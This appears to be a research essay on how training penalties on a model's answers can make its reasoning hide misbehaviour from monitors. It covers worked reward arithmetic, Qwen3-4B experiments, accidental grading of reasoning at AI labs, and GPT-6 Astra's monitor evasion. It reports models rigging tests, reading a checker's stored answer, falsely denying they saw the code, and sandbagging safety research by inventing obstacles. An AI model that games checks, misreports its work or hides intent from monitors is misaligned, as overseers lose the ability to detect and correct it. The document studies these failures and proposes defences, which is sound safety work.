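Suppose the coding model rigs the tests every time and always passes, for a task reward of 1. Sometimes it reasons candidly and writes out its plan to rig them. At other times it does the same thing without mentioning it. A revealing answer costs 0.5. After candid reasoning, 80% of answers reveal the rigging, since the plan is sitting in the model's input. After silent reasoning, only 10% do. The expected rewards are:

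candid: 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

silent: 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

If the model's reasoning starts out candid in half its attempts and silent in the other half, the average reward is 0.775. Candid attempts average 0.175 less than that and silent ones 0.175 more, so training makes silence more common. The model rigs the tests as often as before, but a monitor that reads the reasoning misses more of the rigging.

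The result changes if the model needs to write down the plan in order to carry it out. Suppose silence cuts its success rate to 60%:

silent: 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55

Candour now wins, by 0.60 to 0.55. In general, silence pays when:

penalty × difference in how often the answer reveals > task success lost by staying silent

With these numbers the left side is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, so the model does better by staying silent if that lowers its task success by less than 35 percentage points. If the developer doubled the penalty to 1, perhaps because revealing answers kept turning up, candid reasoning would earn 0.20 and silent reasoning 0.50. Training would then gradually reduce the model's candour, which it had not done under the smaller penalty.

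Feedback spillover seems most dangerous for misbehaviour that takes little thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) borrows a distinction from Emmons and colleagues between reasoning that a model needs to reach its result and reasoning that merely rationalises a result it could have reached anyway. A model that can rig a test in one obvious step can do so almost as easily when it leaves that step out of its reasoning, but a long and complicated deception would probably be much harder to carry out if the model left out the planning.

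The example also holds the 80% fixed, but it would change in real training. While the first term in the update makes candid reasoning rarer, the second teaches the model to write discreet answers after candid reasoning. If the model learns this quickly and the 80% drops to 10%, candid reasoning also earns 0.95 and training no longer discourages it. The developer would then have what it presumably wanted, candid reasoning followed by an answer that doesn't repeat it. But if candid reasoning becomes rare first, the model gets little practice at keeping it out of its answers. Experiments would be needed to find out which happens first.

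### Shared weights

Spillover has a second possible cause, which would operate even if candid and silent reasoning earned the same reward. The answer's part of the update changes the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights to write its reasoning. For a small step of size η, the effect of the answer's update on the reasoning is roughly:

change in log p(z | x) ≈ η × A(y) × [∇ log p(z | x) · ∇ log p(y | x, z)]

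A(y) is the reward minus the baseline, so it is negative for an answer that scores below average. The product in brackets measures how much the two gradients point the same way. If the reasoning and the answer both contain the phrase "ground truth", many of the same weights probably help to produce it in both places. The product is then positive, and penalising the phrase in answers also makes it less likely in reasoning. If the model used largely different weights for the two kinds of text, the product would be near zero and the penalty would have little effect on the reasoning.

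Marks and colleagues call this parametric feedback spillover and describe it as a kind of generalisation, in which a model that has learned to write safe-looking answers comes to write safe-looking text everywhere. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, raise the same worry about training answers to please a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. They add that the effect can also be less direct. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, it may influence the ratings that the preference model learns from. Hiding the reasoning from raters prevents this indirect effect, but the same weights still produce both the reasoning and the answer.

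Both causes limit what a developer's assurances can guarantee. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on the two models' reasoning. This commitment is useful, but a company can keep it fully while its rewards for answers still change the reasoning.

### The Qwen3-4B experiments

Marks and colleagues looked for spillover in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which they trained with REINFORCE on puzzles from Reasoning Gym. The reward was a score for solving the puzzle plus a penalty that depended only on the answer.

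In the simpler setting, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a "shiny metal cube", and whether each one activates a detector. It then predicts whether a new object will activate the detector and briefly explains its answer. The researchers penalised each use of the word "detector" in the explanation, up to a maximum. They did not penalise the word in the reasoning, but it became much rarer there, and in some runs it vanished. Monitoring a model doesn't depend on seeing this word, so the result shows only that a penalty on the explanation can spill over into the reasoning.

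The other setting involves cheating. The model sees a grid of zeros and ones and has to find the size of the largest island of ones. It submits its answer through a command line by running a small checking program, which stores the expected answer in a variable named GROUND_TRUTH. The researchers changed this value by a random amount, so an honest solution always fails. To pass, the model has to open the program and read the stored value, or edit the program to accept any answer.

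The researchers first penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the text the model addressed to its user. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning, but the model kept reading the stored answer and passed as often as before. They interpret this as obfuscation, but it is a weak form because the model typically just used another word. In one example it reasoned that the checking program was "expecting the answer" 22. A search for the penalised phrase would miss this, but a person or a competent monitor would see that the model knew what the checking program would accept.

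The effect of the second penalty is harder to dismiss. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge whether the answer mentioned reading the checking program's code. The judge saw only the short explanation that accompanied each command, not the command or the reasoning. Mentions of reading the code became rarer in the explanations and also in the reasoning. Early in training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the code had GROUND_TRUTH set to 7. Later, its reasoning went through the grid again row by row without mentioning the checking program, so a monitor would have seen an ordinary attempt at the puzzle.

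The explanations also became misleading. In most attempts under the judge penalty, the model read the checking program's code and claimed in the same turn that it could not see the code. The researchers saw nothing like this in runs without the penalty.

The model passed 93.8% of the time without the judge penalty and 82.6% with it. Since an honest solution could not pass, these are rates of successful cheating, and the penalty reduced cheating only modestly. A commenter on the note found the drop somewhat reassuring, since it might mean that hiding a behaviour hurts performance, or that the penalty did partly discourage the behaviour. One of the researchers replied that in a longer run, with 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000, the pass rate was higher, at 87%, and the judge's score for talk of the code in the reasoning was lower, at 0.05 compared with about 0.13 in the shorter runs. The researcher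 was reluctant to conclude much from this single run.

### How far the result reaches

Most objections to these experiments concern how little they resemble the training of a commercial model. They use one small model and a narrow set of tasks. The cheat takes little or no reasoning, and the model can't earn the task reward without cheating. The judge never sees the commands, so the reward strongly encourages the model to conceal what it is doing.

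These are fair points, and the researchers accepted them, but they also reported that the effect was easy to find. The two word penalties were the first they tried, and they needed only a few attempts at the judge's prompt to get the penalty on answers working properly. The result would mean much less if they had searched through dozens of set-ups to find one that produced spillover.

Another objection applies only to the word penalties. A model can avoid a penalty on one word by making that word less likely everywhere, and it can do this with a crude change to the last stage of its calculations, without changing how it reasons. The researchers agreed that this was strong grounds for scepticism about the word-penalty results by themselves, and it was their main reason for trying a judge.

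A larger model might behave differently. Qwen3-4B may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, in which case a penalty on one would affect the other. One commenter expected weaker spillover in models that treat the two as different kinds of text, and suggested telling the model that only its answer could incur a penalty. In the worked example, a model that separates the two might reason candidly and still reveal the rigging in only 20% of its answers. Candour would then earn 0.90 against 0.95 for silence, and the pressure towards silence would fall to a seventh of its earlier level. The product of gradients would probably be smaller too, so both causes would weaken.

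Indirect evidence suggests that reasoning in heavily trained models behaves as a separate kind of text. OpenAI gave 13 reasoning models instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. No frontier model it tested complied more than 15.4% of the time. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B, compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Models that can't avoid a keyword in their reasoning when told to may also be slow to drop it from their reasoning when it is penalised in the answer.

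But a training update changes a model's weights whether or not the model could have changed its reasoning in the same way when instructed. Within the two families of open models that OpenAI examined, the larger models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, so size alone may not protect the reasoning from spillover. The evidence makes weaker spillover in frontier models plausible, but it doesn't measure spillover.

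Critics also pointed out that Qwen3-4B learned to leave something out, which is much easier than encoding its reasoning. A model that needs its reasoning for a hard task can't omit the important part, so it would have to disguise that part, for example by hiding meaning in its choice between synonyms. The researchers noted that others had found this difficult to produce through reinforcement learning. Schulz considers it unclear whether indirect pressure from the answer could lead to encoded reasoning.

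One commenter described an experiment that suggests the opposite. His group penalised a few names in puzzles about what different characters believe, apparently in the reasoning. The model began to use nicknames or filler words, even for names that had never been penalised, and its reasoning relied on some of these substitutes. He suggested penalising the names only in the answer to see whether the same thing happened. Another commenter proposed a detector puzzle with several interlocking rules, too complicated for a small model to solve without writing out the steps. Either experiment would test what happens when leaving something out of the reasoning makes the task harder, which the original tasks did not cover.

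The omission objection therefore limits the finding but doesn't refute it. A monitor might still catch elaborate schemes but start missing simple cheats, which are much of what monitors of coding models now look for.

Direct replications from 2026 seem scarce. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* followed the research note in November 2025. Eleven months later, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treated it as established that direct or indirect pressure can reshape reasoning, citing OpenAI's experiments and a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues. Its own experiments don't penalise answers, so they can't show how common spillover is.

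### Separate models for reasoning and answer

One remedy, proposed by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is to have different models write the reasoning and the answer. Marks and colleagues call these models the mind and the face. The mind reads the prompt and writes the reasoning. The face then reads both and writes the answer the user sees. Penalising the answer can change the face's weights, which don't produce the reasoning.

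The researchers tried a simple version of the method on the detector puzzle, training both models together on the same reward. The word "detector" sometimes survived in the mind's reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. They took this as some positive evidence for the method. The two models share no weights, so the remaining spillover probably came from the penalty multiplying the mind's update, which separating the models does not prevent.

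Schulz describes a more elaborate design in which a third model, whose weights stay fixed, paraphrases the reasoning before the face reads it. This would make it harder for the mind and the face to develop a private code, because rewording might scramble it. It would do little about omission, because if the mind's reasoning leaves out that it rigged the tests, the paraphrase will too.

The two-model design also uses more memory and computation, because both models have to be loaded and the face has to process the whole prompt and all the reasoning before it can write its first word. Without any optimisation, training runs in the checking-program setting took 30% longer than with one model. The researchers put the upper limit at twice the computation, and frequent switches between reasoning and visible text could push it towards that limit.

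A smaller face would be cheaper. A commenter was hopeful that companies might accept the design, since they already pass raw reasoning to a separate summarizer. But summarizers sometimes garble the reasoning, and if a small face did the same, the mistake would end up in the answer itself.

### Taking the penalty out of the reasoning's update

The other remedy leaves the model whole and changes the arithmetic. One of the researchers suggested it in reply to a comment, and the note does not test it. The reasoning's update uses only the task reward, and the answer's update uses the task reward and the penalty:

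T(y) × ∇ log p(z | x) + [T(y) − C(y)] × ∇ log p(y | x, z)

In the first version of the worked example, the update to the reasoning now uses a reward of 1 for both candid and silent reasoning, so it favours neither. If silence cuts task success to 60%, the rewards are 1 for candid reasoning and 0.6 for silent reasoning, a much wider gap than before. The update to the answer still trains the model not to mention the rigging.

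Giving the two terms different weights is technically routine. Zhou and colleagues do it for another reason. Their method scores the reasoning relative to other attempts at the same question, and scores the answer without that comparison. The remedy is also complementary to separate models, because each deals with the cause that the other leaves in place:

| Training arrangement | Does the penalty multiply the reasoning's update? | Can the answer's update change the reasoning through shared weights? |
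|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary update | Yes | Yes |
| Separate models, same reward | Yes | No |
| One model, penalty removed from the reasoning's update | No | Yes |
| Separate models, penalty removed from the reasoning's update | No | No |

A developer can remove the penalty only if the reward comes in separate parts. This was easy in the Qwen3-4B experiments, where one program scored the puzzle and another scored the wording. A preference model typically gives a single number for how good an answer is. If that number is lower partly because the answer is unhelpful and partly because it reveals something awkward, the developer has no separate penalty to remove.

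A developer also wouldn't want to protect the reasoning from every penalty. If a model gives dangerous instructions in its answer, the developer would like it to learn to reason its way to a refusal. If the penalty affects only the answer, the model may keep planning to help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A monitor can read such a plan, but the refusal then depends on the model going against its own reasoning when it writes the answer. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a similar mismatch does harm in mathematics. They argue that if a model's reasoning ends with 7 apples and training pushes it to answer 6 anyway, the model learns to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

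Even when the remedy works perfectly, it protects only readers of the raw reasoning. The company's monitor detects that the model rigged the tests, but the user gets an answer from a model that training has made good at leaving this out.

### Restoring candour afterwards

A developer could also accept some damage and try to repair it. Anwar and colleagues do this with a reward for reasoning that helps to predict what the model does next. For each prompt, they sample several attempts and calculate how much more probable an output is after its own reasoning than after the average of all the reasoning in the group:

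reward = [log p(y | x, z) − log (average over the group of p(y | x, zₖ))] ÷ length of y

Reasoning that reads like an honest attempt gets little reward, because it could come before either an honest solution or a rigged one. A stated plan to rig the tests gets more, because it makes the rigged solution far more predictable. The researchers focus on the least informative reasoning. They apply this reward only to the reasoning tokens, and use a separate constraint on the output tokens to discourage the model from giving familiar phrases private meanings.

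They tested the method on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The model cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the repair, the model cheated in 26.6% of attempts and the monitor caught 37.4% of those, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest attempts. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mainly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

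This method breaks the rule against putting training pressure on the reasoning, although its reward doesn't use a monitor that the model could learn to evade. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to look candid while keeping the ability to conceal. Their starting model had also learned concealment under direct pressure from a monitor, so the method may work better or worse when the concealment comes from penalties on the answer.

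## Whether leakage has changed the reasoning of deployed models

The experiments on feedback spillover used a small research model. OpenAI's newest commercial models are harder to monitor than earlier ones, but leakage may have had nothing to do with that.

A leak doesn't change a model by itself. If ChatGPT prints a paragraph of its hidden reasoning for one user, its weights are the same afterwards, and it will reason in the next conversation just as it would have anyway. The leak matters to later reasoning only if something carries it into training or into the text the model reads. Penalties on leaky answers could do this through feedback spillover. There are four other ways:

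- The company trains the reasoning itself to be fit for users to read.
- Users rate the summaries, and their ratings enter the reward.
- Leaked reasoning ends up in the training data of later models.
- Models learn that someone reads their reasoning.

### Training the reasoning to look presentable

If a customer discovered that a chatbot's hidden reasoning contained a rude remark about her, the company could respond by penalising rude reasoning. The company would then have less to hide, so the next leak would do less harm.

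In its March 2025 work on models that rigged software tests, OpenAI tried penalizing reasoning to stop cheating rather than leaks. In one training run, it lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor, GPT-4o, flagged the reasoning, and it did a comparison run without that penalty.

The penalised model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but GPT-4o missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In OpenAI's example from the comparison run, the model wrote openly that it would make the testing software skip every test. The penalised model instead wrote at length, as if debugging, about a counter that seemed to go up at the wrong moment. It then deleted the check from a test so that the test would always pass.

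GPT-4o saw only the reasoning when it set the penalty, so the model being trained could avoid the penalty by keeping its plan out of the reasoning. OpenAI designed the experiment this way to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. Also grading the code edits would make this kind of cheating harder. OpenAI still advised developers against strong pressure on the reasoning, and urged great caution even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell when a model starts hiding its intent.

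The experiment, now more than a year old, shows the risks of cleaning up the reasoning, but it does not show that any company has done so because of leaks. In its 2026 post on controllability, OpenAI repeated its commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Outsiders mostly have to trust that it keeps this commitment.

### When a summarizer stops protecting the reasoning

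A company that uses a separate summarizer can avoid cleaning up the reasoning, because the summarizer can leave out rude remarks without lowering the reasoning model's reward. A monitor can then still read those remarks in the reasoning.

The protection fails if scores for the summary enter the reasoning model's reward. Suppose users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each summary, and the company uses the clicks to train the model that reasons. If z is the reasoning, b the summary and r(b) the user's rating, the reasoning's part of the update now includes:

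r(b) × ∇ log p(z | x)

This is true even if the summarizer's weights never change. The summarizer is in effect part of the grader, because it reads the reasoning and produces the text the score depends on.

A stricter summarizer would weaken this pressure but not remove it. Suppose a coding model writes out its plan to rig some tests, and the summary mentions the plan 20% of the time. If each mention leads to a bad rating that reduces the model's reward by 0.5, writing out the plan reduces its reward by an average of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If the summary mentioned the plan only 1% of the time, the average penalty would be 0.005. Keeping summary ratings out of the reasoning model's reward would eliminate this penalty.

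That may be harder than it sounds, because a user who has read both the summary and the answer may give only one rating, and the company can't easily tell which she disliked. It could avoid the problem by training only on ratings from users who saw no summary. This argument is based on how rewards work, not on a reported case, and OpenAI's 2025 post, which proposed the separate summarizer as a shield, doesn't discuss ratings.

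The summarizer also needs its own weights. If a company used the reasoning model to write the summaries and trained it to make them cleaner, that training could also make the reasoning cleaner, because the same weights produce both.

Even a well-isolated summarizer can't filter what the reasoning model writes in its answer or prints when a user probes it. To penalise leaks there, a company might build a grader that compares the answer with the hidden reasoning, which is the surest way to recognise copied text. But the model can reduce the overlap by changing either text, so the grader would put direct pressure on the reasoning even if the company wanted only to fix the answers. A grader that searches the answer for phrases such as "Okay, let me try" would avoid this direct pressure, though its penalties could still affect the reasoning indirectly.

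### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let graders see hidden reasoning during training. Neither company was trying to deal with leakage, but the accidents are still relevant because they exposed the reasoning of commercial models to possible training pressure, which the small experiments could only imitate.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the main account, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, in 2026 after OpenAI showed it an early draft of its findings. At Anthropic, graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At OpenAI, a grader with such access scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts, used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the problem when it ran a new automatic system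 for detecting such grading on past training.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also lists a miscommunication about the exposure of Opus 4's reasoning.

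These percentages measure how often a grader could see the reasoning, not how much the reasoning changed. A grader that saw the reasoning but ignored it would put no direct pressure on it. According to Redwood, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no clear effect. A monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor does across a set of tests, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

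OpenAI also deliberately put pressure on reasoning in several experiments, for instance to make it sound more confident, and found that various amounts of training did not change the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It still worried about effects too rare to noticeably change an average.

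In Redwood's hypothetical case, the model mentions a power-seeking goal in its reasoning in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores. The grader marks down those attempts and no others. The share of all training attempts involved is:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million

(Redwood gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) During training, the model learns to leave the goal out of its reasoning but still has the goal. The average scores from the two kinds of grader would barely differ, and the monitorability score might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before.

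Commercial training runs are so large that even 0.0015% of one can be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that this run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.0015% would be 150 million tokens. That could be more than many experiments on obfuscation use in total. OpenAI treats the real size as commercially sensitive.

The comparison of graders was also too coarse to detect a small effect. Redwood points out that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither saw the reasoning. An extra 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning could easily go unnoticed.

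Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that this training had made the models suppress talk of power-seeking goals or similar matters. Even if it had, Redwood expected monitors to catch specific harmful actions about as well as before, since a model would probably still write out its plans for them. But the company would lose early evidence that a model had goals it shouldn't have. Later models trained on that model's outputs might also learn to suppress such talk.

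OpenAI's staff told Redwood that the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well be right, because a company that reads many of its models' attempts would probably notice if a model announced a wish for power in one of every thousand. It might not notice if something vaguer disappeared. Redwood suggested repeating the deliberate-pressure experiments with rare statements of this kind, which training may change at a different speed from a confident tone.

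The same difficulty would apply to a penalty meant to stop leaks. The penalty would affect only the small share of attempts in which reasoning leaked, and if those attempts tended to contain the most awkward reasoning, an average over ordinary tasks would be a poor way to detect any damage.

### Leaked text in the training data of later models

People post conversations with chatbots online, and AI companies train on text from the web. Leaked reasoning and summaries could therefore end up in a later model's training data. A model trained on many summaries might learn to write reasoning that resembles them, without the abandoned guesses and admissions that make raw reasoning useful to a monitor.

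Some evidence covers the broader practice of training on models' outputs. Redwood says OpenAI sometimes trains new models on outputs from earlier ones, and worries that the new models could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. A commenter on the review added that this might do harm even if the earlier model were easy to monitor, because the new model could learn that its reasoning should look nice. The commenter was unsure how much either problem matters in practice.

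More direct evidence came in November 2026, when *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reported an OpenAI team's finding that data generated by models can make later models better at controlling their reasoning. That is a reason to take inheritance seriously. But a company can produce such data from its own models without any leak, and stray passages from the web are presumably a tiny fraction of its training data.

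Leakage would matter more for a rival that deliberately trains on hidden reasoning it has extracted. When Zhang and colleagues trained a student model on reconstructed reasoning, the student got better at solving problems, but problem-solving scores don't measure whether its own reasoning became harder to monitor.

### Can a model that expects readers reshape its reasoning?

Companies write publicly about monitoring hidden reasoning, and their models learn from public text, so a model may well have learned that its reasoning is monitored. Leaked passages and news reports about them would give it more evidence. This knowledge need not change its reasoning if the model has nothing to gain from hiding anything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the reasoning as "a private space", meaning that training doesn't punish the model for what it writes there. On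 this view, reasoning stays candid because it isn't penalized, so a model could remain candid even if it knew about the monitor.

The models of that time seemed more candid in their reasoning than in their answers. OpenAI asked several of them, from o3-mini to GPT-5 Thinking, follow-up questions such as whether they had done "something sketchy". A monitor got more information from the reasoning behind the replies than from the replies alone. Even if these models expected people to read their reasoning, they were still less guarded in it than in their replies to users.

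A model with a reason to hide something would also need the ability to do so. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and tried to measure it with CoT-Control, a test of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task takes a problem from an existing benchmark and adds one instruction about how to reason.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instructions applied to their final answers, while current frontier models scored at most 15.4% when the instructions applied to their reasoning. The models could therefore follow such instructions, but seldom did so while reasoning. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

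The researchers told some models that a monitor was reading their reasoning, to simulate a motive for hiding something. This raised scores by up to four percentage points. They also used software to search for prompts that increased control, but most of the improvement disappeared with new kinds of instruction.

The Decoder also gives a much higher score, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists that model among the 13 tested, so OpenAI probably left it out of its 15.4% maximum because it was no longer a current frontier model. Anthropic let users read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, and anyone can read DeepSeek-R1's, but R1 had the lowest score of all, 0.1%. Two models from different companies aren't enough to establish whether having readers teaches a model to control what it writes in its reasoning, though R1 shows that a model can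 have public reasoning and almost no control over it.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model affected by OpenAI's accidental grading, controlled only 0.3% of its reasoning at 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the accident had no visible effect on the model's ability to control its reasoning. This doesn't rule out Redwood's hypothetical case, because a model could learn to omit one kind of statement and still be bad at following instructions about capital letters.

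OpenAI wants to measure whether a model with bad goals could disguise its reasoning to protect them, but it acknowledges that following instructions is only a proxy for this. The test covers only a few kinds of control, so it could overestimate or underestimate that ability.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The low scores have since risen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on reasoning of similar length, because longer reasoning is harder to control. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

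In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating between capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning deciding whether to comply and then wrote normally, while Astra did the whole calculation in alternating case. In another example, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug and still got the answer right.

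The second example is weaker evidence, because a model can recall a name without working through any steps. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed in unrelated text, so a long and difficult deception would probably still leave traces in its written reasoning. But Astra can do more than earlier models without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as those earlier models could.

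Astra also provides the best evidence that expecting a reader can affect a model's reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it shorten the reasoning disproportionately, sometimes enough to evade a monitor that had access only to the reasoning. However, Astra was told about the monitor in its prompt and did not learn of it through a leak.

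Astra's monitorability also fell in tests that didn't encourage it to hide anything. Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed in several tests but remained in others. In one of those, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning presented the answers as though Astra had reached them independently.

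Monitors that read a model's actions and answers, but not its reasoning, did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly real progress, since Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But Astra was also easier to catch because it was clumsier at hiding what it did. In a test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments.

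OpenAI's own research offers an example of how this loss of information can look. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's report that Astra had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when staff gave it safety research to do. In most of these sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag it. OpenAI then tested Astra on matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that this was strategic, and suggested that Astra might find such tasks suspicious but avoid refusing them openly.

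The decline seems to have continued. In November 2026, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

### What OpenAI thinks caused the fall

OpenAI writes in the Astra system card that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". If so, neither a deliberate clean-up of the reasoning nor another large accident explains the change. The statement does not exclude small mistakes, which may not count as "significant", or feedback spillover, which is not "direct".

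The company is also quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas in the open model OLMo-3-7B it fell sharply. Astra's control also increased along with its ability to solve problems without writing out the steps.

In December 2025, OpenAI studied two of its large training runs and found that reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but it warned that much larger runs might. It suggested that length limits could encourage a model to reason less, and it raised feedback spillover and random drift during training as other possibilities. A length limit would be consistent with Astra's short reasoning, though OpenAI has not identified it as the cause.

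The November study reported by Pachocki found that models that were better at predicting text before reinforcement learning could do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning. The finding about architecture is consistent with the system card, which rules out architecture only as an explanation for Astra's greater control. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

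Neither the system card's discussion of causes nor the summary of the November study mentions leakage, and no other account cited here attributes the fall in monitorability to it. The question is still open, since OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, quoted by The Stack, said in September that the company was still investigating why monitorability was decreasing.

One of the causes OpenAI names could include an effect of leakage. For instance, if the company penalised answers that contained stray reasoning, any spillover into the model's reasoning would look like an effect of reinforcement learning. To isolate it, OpenAI could train the same model with and without that penalty, much as it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. The checks described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which measure monitorability during training as well as before deployment, might provide some evidence without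 training the model again. A drop in monitorability that began soon after the company introduced a penalty for leaks would at least justify running the full comparison.
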